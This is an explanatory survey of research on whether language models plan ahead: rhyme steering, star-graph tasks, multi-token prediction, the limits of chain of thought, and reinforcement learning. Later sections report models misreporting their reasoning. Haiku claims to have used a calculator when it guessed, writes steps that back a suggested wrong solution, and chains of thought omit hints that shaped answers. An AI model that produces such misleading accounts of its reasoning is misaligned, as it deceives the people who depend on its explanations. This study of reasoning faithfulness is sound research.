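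The open models also seem to prepare for a sound more than for a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme groups. Haiku, by contrast, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

Some small models seem not to plan their rhymes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both promoted "habit" early on and, when suppressed, changed the words leading up to it. Features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the word, when sound features and features for compulsion ("had to grab") together favoured it.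 The Haiku researchers had originally expected to find this kind of improvisation.

### The line break and the last word

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but this does not by itself show that a model has planned anything. A model that improvises could use the activations at "fright" only when it reaches the point where a rhyme is due. If someone changes those activations to resemble those for "fear", the model will pick up the wrong sound and write "appear" instead of "night". The effect is much like editing the prompt. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there is something the model has copied or calculated.

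In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the line break with the first word of the second line in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at each position. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break was clearly more accurate, even though the first word of the second line is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than one that used only word frequencies, so the couplets seem to require something that ordinary text does not.

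They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations from one to the other at a single position. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
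|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. In its early layers, changing the last word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, most of this influence moved from the last word to the line break. Replacing layer 33 alone at the line break redirected 63% of rhymes, the most for any single layer.

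Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching the three heads that attend most strongly to the last word had almost no effect, but patching all five redirected 46% of rhymes. In a stricter test, changing only the information these heads copied from the last word redirected 57% of rhymes, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing a whole layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

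These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines, and the result at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The pattern has better support. When Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on the largest model in each family, using steering and far more lines, again only Gemma-3 27B responded at the line break. Maar and colleagues found the same in their own experiments, and also saw a strong effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui's study did not include.

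In the large Qwen and Llama models, rhyme information can be read at the line break, but changing it makes almost no difference. The line break may simply pick up this information by attending to the preceding word. Even Gemma-3 27B does not depend entirely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the line break, the model could still rhyme by using the last word. It failed only when they blocked both.

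### Why Haiku and most open models differ

Size explains only part of the difference. Gemma-3 shows the effect at 27 billion parameters but not at 12 billion, and larger Qwen models were steadily better at planning for "a" and "an". But Gemma2 9B shows the effect, while Llama-3.1 70B does not. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so Haiku can't be included in this comparison.

Both open models that use the line break belong to Google's Gemma series, which suggests that something about how Google builds or trains them matters. Later training to follow instructions is not the cause, because the base versions show the effect too. Gemma's larger vocabulary doesn't seem to explain it either. About 70% of the rhyming words in the study by Maar and colleagues are single tokens for Gemma, against 51% for Llama and Qwen, but the main results barely changed when they kept only first lines ending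 in words that are single tokens for every model. Gemma-3 12B shows no effect, although it belongs to the same series as the 27-billion-parameter model. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

The research methods also differ, but this probably explains less. Hanna and Ameisen used nearly the same technique on Qwen as the Haiku study did and still found little backward planning in couplets, so method is unlikely to account for the gap between those two models. But the Haiku study's method may have made the line break look more important than it is because, as Maar and colleagues point out, the study did not analyse the last word of the first line. Haiku may use both positions, as the two Gemma models do. The carrot couplet was also one of the successes that the researchers chose to present.

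Haiku most likely does plan rhymes further ahead than most of these open models, but nobody has isolated the reason. All the models in these studies are now well behind the best. Planning increased with size within a model family, so the largest current models may plan more than Haiku did, but the couplet experiments cannot show how much more.

### Code, paragraphs and whole responses

Writing code often requires preparing for something that comes later. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that Gemma-2-2B could solve and looked for features in the model that promoted a later token and influenced the text before it. They classified the model as planning in 13 exercises and improvising in 11. The other 36 received neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because steering reduced the output to nonsense.

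In one exercise, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma and then an instruction to sort by that element. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

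Another of their examples is weaker. The model wrote a formula for the tetrahedral numbers that includes the factor (n + 2), and the earliest feature promoting "2" was in the first layer at the word "find" in the task description. Activations depend only on the text so far, and "find" appears to come before the description mentions tetrahedral numbers. If so, the feature could not yet have been a plan for this formula, although suppressing it did change the program. A feature that promotes a token as common as "2" may have many other functions.

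The base version of the model solved all 11 exercises in which the later version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the later version planned. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model wrote a wrong formula containing a minus sign, but it wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the features promoting that sign. They conclude that the base model already plans and that later training helps it choose better plans, though 13 exercises are only enough to suggest this.

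Evidence on whether models plan whole paragraphs ahead comes almost entirely from decoding their activations. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a paragraph from Llama-3.2 3B's activations at the break just before it. In one method, they placed the activations in an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote.

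| What the predicted paragraph was based on | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations in an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations through the trained map | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break are thus about as informative as the first five tokens. They reveal the general subject much better than the details. With the trained map, 76% of the reconstructions were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared even moderately specific details. The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt. About 61% of those outlines matched the subject at least slightly, and few contained the right details.

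Information about the next paragraph also appears late. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Text decoded from the last few tokens of the first paragraph had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the paragraph break and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to have encoded little about the second paragraph until it had finished the first.

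Pochinkov and colleagues count it as planning if information about later text can be decoded before the model writes it. This is a looser standard than forward and backward planning, and they acknowledge that a probe might infer a plan the model does not have. They also combined layers from two sets of activations, one preceding a paragraph on kidney disease and the other a paragraph on monster trucks. The layers roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on which topic appeared. But they ran this test in an empty prompt, so the transplanted activations were the only source of information. In the original text, the model could also use the prompt, which named the topic of the coming paragraph. The experiment therefore shows where the information is, but not that the model relies on it when it writes normally.

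The only causal test at the scale of a whole response, Hanna and Ameisen's animal-story experiment, had a negative result. They add that little in the stories led up to the choice of animal anyway. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

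## Whether next-word training teaches a model to look ahead

During training, a language model predicts each word of a text that already exists. Suppose the text is "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", and the model expects "a" after "is". Training makes "an" a little more likely there, but the model then predicts the next word from the real text, which has "an", so it never has to finish a sentence that it began badly. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may be one reason why the Qwen models plan so little.

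Next-word training still rewards some preparation. The writer chose "an" because "accountant" was coming, so a model that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" better. When the model predicts a late word badly, the correction also changes the calculations at earlier positions that fed into that prediction through attention. Much of the debate over how much preparation models learn this way has focused on one small puzzle.

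### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed an easy task that next-word training fails to teach. The task uses a star graph, in which several arms of numbered points run outwards from a centre. The prompt lists all the links between points in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them.

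Suppose a graph has five arms of four points each, joined at a centre. The centre is 7, the goal is 90, and the correct path is 7, 31, 58, 4, 90. The first step is hard because five links leave the centre, and you can tell that 31 is right only by following its arm to the end or tracing the path back from 90. After that, each step is easy because only one link leads onwards.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts 58 with the correct 31 already in front of it. It only has to find the link that starts with 31 and copy the other number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model can copy, the last three steps have nothing more to teach it, and it has to learn to trace a whole arm from the first step alone. That step gives almost no guidance, because a method that traces two links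 correctly and gets the third wrong scores no better than a guess. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of three links, training may have to search 10³ = 1,000 combinations with no sign of getting closer. The model therefore guesses the first step and copies the rest:

$$P(\text{correct path}) = \tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 20\%$$

The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini is a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large had already learned from ordinary text, and Mamba has a different design that carries earlier text forward in a running memory. The table shows the results for five experimental conditions.

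| Training method | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Same, with the path written from the goal back | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Whole path predicted with its earlier points hidden | 0% | 99% | 0% |

When the researchers supplied a random first step, the ordinary models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The second row shows that all three networks can learn to trace an arm if each step has its own training signal. In the third row, where copying is impossible, the two networks trained from scratch could not learn even the training examples, but GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back to the hard one.

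This failure differs from the one described in an older objection, that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. That argument assumes that training has produced a good next-word predictor that makes occasional mistakes. On the star graph, the model predicts the first step badly, but models given the correct first step rarely went wrong afterwards, even on paths of 40 points.

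Bachmann and Nagarajan add that software that checks the output and backtracks could fix accumulated errors but not this failure. This claim seems too strong for the star graph, since a program could have the model follow each of the five arms and keep the one that ends at 90. This approach would work poorly for problems with thousands of possible first steps.

### How much the puzzle shows

Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, training small transformers 11 times for each number of arms from two to five. None of them learned the task. They also failed when they had to name only the first step. The easy steps therefore do not interfere with learning the hard first step, but they do not help with it either.

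A later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), showed that small changes make the task learnable with next-word training. One change is to hide or replace some of the path's earlier points during training, a common way of adding noise to data. If the model has to predict 58 without seeing 31, it cannot copy, but it can trace back from 90 to 4 and from 4 to 58, a shorter version of what the first step requires. Success became rarer as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-word prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

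The reply does not show that plain teacher forcing can solve the original puzzle, but it weakens the case for a general defect. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but did not test, that models trained this way would write stories with arbitrary twists, because they would learn to explain a twist after the fact and never to prepare for it. A large collection of ordinary text probably contains many easier versions of any kind of preparation, whereas the star graph removes them by design. Bachmann and Nagarajan also acknowledge that they tested no very large models, and that a model that had seen path-finding worked out step by step might learn the task.

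### Predicting several tokens at once

A more direct remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict the next k tokens from each position. The network gets k output units, called heads, one for each distance ahead. At each position t, training minimises their average error:

$$L_t = -\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) + \cdots + \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)}{k}$$

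Here $p_m$ is the probability from the head that predicts m tokens ahead, and k = 1 gives ordinary next-word training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on star graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many graphs they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 graphs. The trained model writes its answer one token at a time using only the first head, so the improvement comes entirely from training.

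They worked out why using the smallest version, where the path has only a start, a middle point and an end. At the first step, the second head has to predict the end point, which is already in the prompt, so the first layer quickly learns to attend to it. The second layer then only needs to find the link that leads to the end point, and the other number in that link is the answer. In ordinary training, the first layer gets no separate signal to attend to the end point, and doing so doesn't help until the second layer can use the result. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, but the researchers saw the same attention pattern in an eight-layer one trained on five arms.

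Multi-token prediction does more than prevent copying. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every point, so that knowing one point does not determine the next. Ordinary training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. The gains on other problems varied widely. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. In 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

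Some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3 model, already train models to predict additional tokens, but this can make ordinary next-word prediction worse. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), three such methods all had this effect on a set of short stories. The paper proposes training the network to predict its own next internal state instead, and a network trained this way solved nearly all the star graphs. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a network that runs several steps ahead in its activations before it produces a token. This improved its performance on structured puzzles such as Sudoku, but the training takes a lot of computing power.

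### How far ahead the activations reach

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations before it starts writing reveal about what it will do later. They trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-3, some with next-word and some with multi-token prediction. A second network then compressed the activations into a limited set of codes. One code, A, summarised the model's processing of the prompt, and another, B, summarised its final-layer state at a later token. They calculated the mutual information between the two, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

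$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. On a path-finding task, the information stayed high across the whole path. On short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would fit a method that works back from the goal.

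The researchers also tested what they call branch awareness, meaning whether a model that writes one correct answer also represents another. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. The ratio in the table compares the information about the unwritten correct path with that about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the model distinguished the two.

| Path length | Training | Ratio | Accuracy |
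|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Next-word | 7.6 | 92% |
| 4 points | Multi-token | 6.3 | 88% |
| 6 points | Next-word | 1.5 | 60% |
| 6 points | Multi-token | 1.8 | 85% |

Next-word training thus produced models that solved most of the short problems and represented alternatives they did not use. This is compatible with the star-graph result, because Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed that short paths are easier to learn, and these graphs also had the same start and goal numbers every time. Guessing may also do well when there are two correct paths and one decoy, so the 60% on longer paths is weak evidence of lookahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. Mutual information, like a probe, shows what the activations contain but not whether the model uses it.

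### Networks that play games

Some of the clearest examples of lookahead come from networks that play games, and Nainani and colleagues summarise two. Jenner and colleagues trained probes on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, and found representations of the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and found that its activations encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

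Neither Leela nor the Sokoban network learned from text. Leela learned largely by predicting which moves a tree search favoured in games it played against itself. The search had examined later positions, so the moves Leela learned to predict already reflected lookahead. The Sokoban network had no search to imitate and learned by trial and error from rewards. Both cases show that networks can represent later moves internally. Leela's case also shows that prediction can teach a network to do this when the right answer depends on what comes later.

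Writers often plan, but a text seldom records the alternatives they rejected. The best evidence that next-word training alone can teach a model to look ahead still comes from the rhyme experiments, in which base versions of two Gemma models held information about the coming rhyme at the line break.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan

In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words and is rewarded only if the result is good, so a wrong first step can spoil the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan, though they did not test it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier doubted that reinforcement learning would help a model that cannot plan, because a model that never produces a correct plan is never rewarded for one. This objection carries little weight for a five-armed star graph, where one guess in five succeeds,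 but more for problems where guesses almost never succeed.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, give a different account of why such training helps. In a one-layer transformer that learned routes on a fixed map of 100 points, they showed that ordinary training on sample routes teaches the model to reproduce how often each next step appears in those routes. If 7 out of 10 training routes that passed through point A on the way to destination T went to B next, then on routes to T the model goes from A to B with probability 0.7. If no training route to T passed through A, its choice at A is arbitrary.

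They also proved that a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct routes amounts, in each round, to ordinary training on the correct routes the model has just produced. In this setting, it still did better than training on the original data, because trial and error found routes that the data lacked.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2026) shows that rewards alone can teach a transformer to search a branching tree. One attention head tracks earlier moves, while another detects dead ends and triggers backtracking. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the model succeeded on deeper ones. But the model cannot see where the goal is, so it has to search by moving and observing the result instead of working out a route before the first move.

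Models trained with reinforcement learning do not necessarily plan far ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way to write out its reasoning on 12 kinds of task. One task was to count how often a digit appeared and decide whether the total was odd or even. Probes on the model's activations predicted the answer no better than chance until it had counted the last digit, when their accuracy jumped to 97%. This is a severe test, because the model would have to do the whole count internally to have the answer early. A model could plan the procedure without computing its outcome, but the probes also had trouble predicting how long the reasoning would be, except where the length of the question indicated it. The other model in the study, Qwen3 32B, is also a reasoning model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect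 of reinforcement learning.

Nainani and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma versions comes closer to a direct test. The base version did worse on the programming exercises in which the later version planned, but the researchers had kept only exercises that the later version solved, so the base version could not have come out ahead. The later version's extra training also included more than reinforcement learning. A direct test would apply the same interventions to one model just before and just after reinforcement learning, which none of these studies does.

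## What writing out the steps adds

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can work through in one forward pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result and use every layer again. A puzzle about objects that change places shows how much this can help.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a model has to work out where A is after five swaps.

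| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |

If the model writes out the arrangement after each swap, each step only requires exchanging two letters in the latest one. A list of 5,000 swaps takes longer than a list of five, but no single step is harder.

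If the model has to answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its layers. It could do this faster than one swap at a time by merging neighbouring swaps into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. For example, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 has the same effect as moving the first object to third place. A list of n swaps then takes about log₂ n rounds of merging, or 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. A deeper network can handle a longer list, but any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list.

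Some long lists don't cause this problem. To find out which side of a coin is up after 1,000 instructions to flip it or leave it, a model only has to count the flips, and attention can gather them from the whole list at once. Counting is not enough for the swaps because their order matters. The first two swaps in the table put A third, but in the opposite order they would put A second.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Only the models that wrote out the running arrangement solved the task well. The others mostly stayed near 20%, the score for guessing one position out of five. The researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate results at each position in the input, without feeding the predictions back in. These models did much worse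 than the ones that could build on what they had written, which suggests that the written steps helped not only by giving the models more correct results to learn from.

### Expressive power: TC0 and P

Theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n². Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). Counting, sorting and multiplication are all in TC0. P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n.

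Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of layers is fixed and the number of digits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they extended their analysis to models that write out intermediate steps. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues and a later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

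| Written steps | What a transformer with fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Five objects tracked through n moves |
| About n² | Whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because it allows too few possible chains. If each token is a yes or a no, a chain of 3 log₂ n tokens has only n³ possible versions, and a circuit can try them all in parallel. With more steps, the model can simulate a circuit of any depth by writing one token for each gate. At each step, attention finds the values of the gate's inputs, the feed-forward network calculates the gate's output, and the model writes that output for later gates to use. Li and colleagues used this construction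 to show that about T written steps are enough for any circuit with T gates.

Computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC0 but have not proved it. The five-object puzzle is also outside TC0 only if a standard conjecture holds, and that conjecture was still open in September 2026. The case for written steps is firmer when precision is fixed, as in real models, which typically store numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Li and colleagues proved that a single pass at fixed precision falls within AC0, a smaller class that has no majority gates. Circuits in AC0 provably cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, but a transformer that writes out its steps can.

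These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may never find that setting, and a polynomial number of steps may be far too many to run, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The limits on a single pass also apply only to inputs that can grow without bound. By the merging argument above, 20 rounds would cover a million swaps, so the theorems do not rule out a hundred-layer model that can track any list it is likely to be given.

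### Taking the chain away

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces the model's chain with filler or copies of the question, the answer comes from a fixed number of passes, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

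Their main test is the A5 word problem, a version of the five-object puzzle. Every move, such as rotating three objects, is equivalent to an even number of swaps, so there are 60 possible arrangements instead of 120. This removes a shortcut, since a model given single swaps could count them to rule out half of the arrangements. If the conjecture mentioned above is true, the best possible score on long lists is what guessing would get, 1 in 60 or 1.7%. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on this task and on two others that also have 60 possible answers but that a shallow circuit can solve. The table gives results for lists of 128 moves.

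| Task | Ceiling | Trained to write steps | Same model, chain erased | Trained to answer immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial with 60 positions | 100% | 100% | about 1.7% | 100% |
| Rearranging four objects and turning a dial with five positions | 100% | 100% | about 1.7% | 25% |
| Rearranging five objects (A5) | 1.7% | 100% | about 1.7% | about 1.7% |

Erasing the chain reduced the A5 model to guessing, as the theorem predicts. But it also reduced the dial model to guessing, although a network of the same size learned to solve the dial in one pass. A model that has learned to use a chain can therefore fail without it even when the task doesn't require one. The last column is better evidence that A5 needs written steps, because those models never learned to depend on a chain and were trained to give the correct running result at every position.

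For the task in the middle row, a network could compute the answer in one pass, but training did not produce the full method. The models learned only the part that relies on counting, which narrowed the answer to four candidates, and they guessed among those.

Without a chain, deeper networks could track more moves on A5, as expected. Two-layer networks could track about 8, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. Four-layer models trained to write only every second arrangement never did better than guessing. Four layers are easily enough to combine two moves, so this failure has to do with training rather than depth.

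He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters the A5 problem in words, describing an object that turns from one named orientation to another. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model got 62% right after four moves and 29% after eight. With filler or no reasoning, no model exceeded 3%. Without reasoning, the models again did just as badly on the dial, although the researchers had expected that removing it would barely lower accuracy there. The prompt described the dial with the same 60 orientation names, so the models may not have noticed that they could add up the moves.

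### Cutting and shuffling solutions to mathematics problems

The same interventions work on ordinary mathematics tests, although the ceilings of those tests are unknown. He and colleagues had four open reasoning models write their solutions, edited the text and then made each model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the text with filler lowered the models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder US contest, it lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 82 points.

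They also kept only the first part of each chain. These are the results for Qwen3 32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13% | 16% |
| First 50% | 33% | 38% |
| First 75% | 60% | 68% |

After a quarter of the chain, the model could seldom give the answer, and its accuracy rose about as fast as the answers appeared in the text. For these problems, the model was evidently still working out the answer as it wrote, rather than writing out steps for an answer it already knew.

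Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models can extract answers from chains that are thinned out and reordered. The model had written the steps in order before they were shuffled, and afterwards it only had to find the sentence that stated the answer, so these results don't show that the order of the steps is unimportant. When He and colleagues shuffled individual tokens, Qwen3 32B did no better than with an empty chain, although 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer.

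A drop in accuracy after shuffling is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues built two simple programs that produce an answer from the same chain. One picks the most frequent item and remains perfectly accurate when the chain is shuffled. The other first checks that the chain has its usual format, and its accuracy falls to chance. Since the chains are identical, the difference in accuracy reflects only how each program uses them.

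### Changing or removing a step

Another test is to change one intermediate result and see whether the answer changes with it, as with the 42 in 17 × 6. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model writes that a woman with five apples buys three more, for a total of eight. The researchers change this to seven more and a total of twelve. The model may continue with twelve, ignore the change and continue with eight, or point out that the number in the problem is three. Only the first response shows that the answer depends on the altered step. The third does not show that the steps are useless, because a careful person would also check a suspicious number against the question.

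In such tests, a model that is only copying an answer can also appear to reason. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 12", and a model may just repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by putting a wrong final line after correct working. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. When the researchers removed only the final line, a 3-billion-parameter model became almost 20 times less sensitive to errors near the end of the chain. Earlier studies of small models may therefore have measured the influence of the final line more than that of the working.

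*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the written reasoning of 16 commercial and open models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and one step alone was almost never enough to recover the answer. On GSM8K, 54% of the steps written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were necessary. For most general-purpose models, the steps made almost no difference to the answer.

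This suggests that training to reason makes a model depend more on what it writes. One exception is xAI's Grok-4, which depended on its steps less in reasoning mode than outside it when judging whether a film review was positive. The o4-mini result also needs care, because film reviews were apparently among the five tasks. Judging a one-sentence review hardly takes a chain of inferences, so o4-mini may rely on steps it doesn't need, much like the dial model.

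### Answers settled before the steps

A model can also reach a decision first and then write reasons for it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence from activations before the decision appeared, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations towards the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote a justification for the new choice instead of resisting it. The early activations therefore influence the outcome, but steering rarely reversed the decision at the low end of that range, so the written reasoning may also matter.

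A suggested answer can have the same effect. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, describes a case in which Haiku was asked to check a wrong solution to a hard problem. Haiku wrote steps that supported the solution, and the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from that solution to produce them. When no solution was suggested, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

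Models sometimes write out reasons to fit an answer they already leaned towards, without being prompted to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparing the release dates of two films. It answered yes whichever way round the question was put, but the two answers cannot both be right. A likely explanation is that the model leaned towards "yes" and then produced reasons to fit.

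Even if a model needs every step it writes, its chain may leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint it started from. Anthropic scored an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on whether it disclosed such influences. Reinforcement learning raised the score at first, but the score levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

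### Why difficulty matters

A model can need the steps it writes for some questions but not for others. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on easy and hard questions. On MMLU questions that mostly required recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before there was any sign of it in the text. On hard GPQA questions that required several inferences, the answer emerged during the reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

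Even in the easier chains, some of the text reflected a real change in the expected answer. The model backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in that answer. When stopped early, the model could usually still give the right answer, which makes the probe results more convincing.

How difficult a problem is, in this sense, depends on what a particular model can do in one pass. In He and colleagues' tests, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems with their written steps erased, and the largest model solved the most. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved many short mathematics problems without writing any steps, so it may often not need them for similar problems. As models improve, a newer model may not need to write out steps for problems where its predecessor did, though it would still need to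 for harder ones.

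## What reinforcement learning adds

A base model can write out its steps, but it often writes too few or gets them wrong. Developers turn it into a reasoning model mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in early 2025 that rewarding correct final answers can be enough to produce long, detailed chains of thought. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or just makes it more reliable on problems it would previously have solved once in a hundred tries.

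### Rewarding a group of answers

In DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group. As Wen, Liu and colleagues set out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), the advantage of answer i is

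$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

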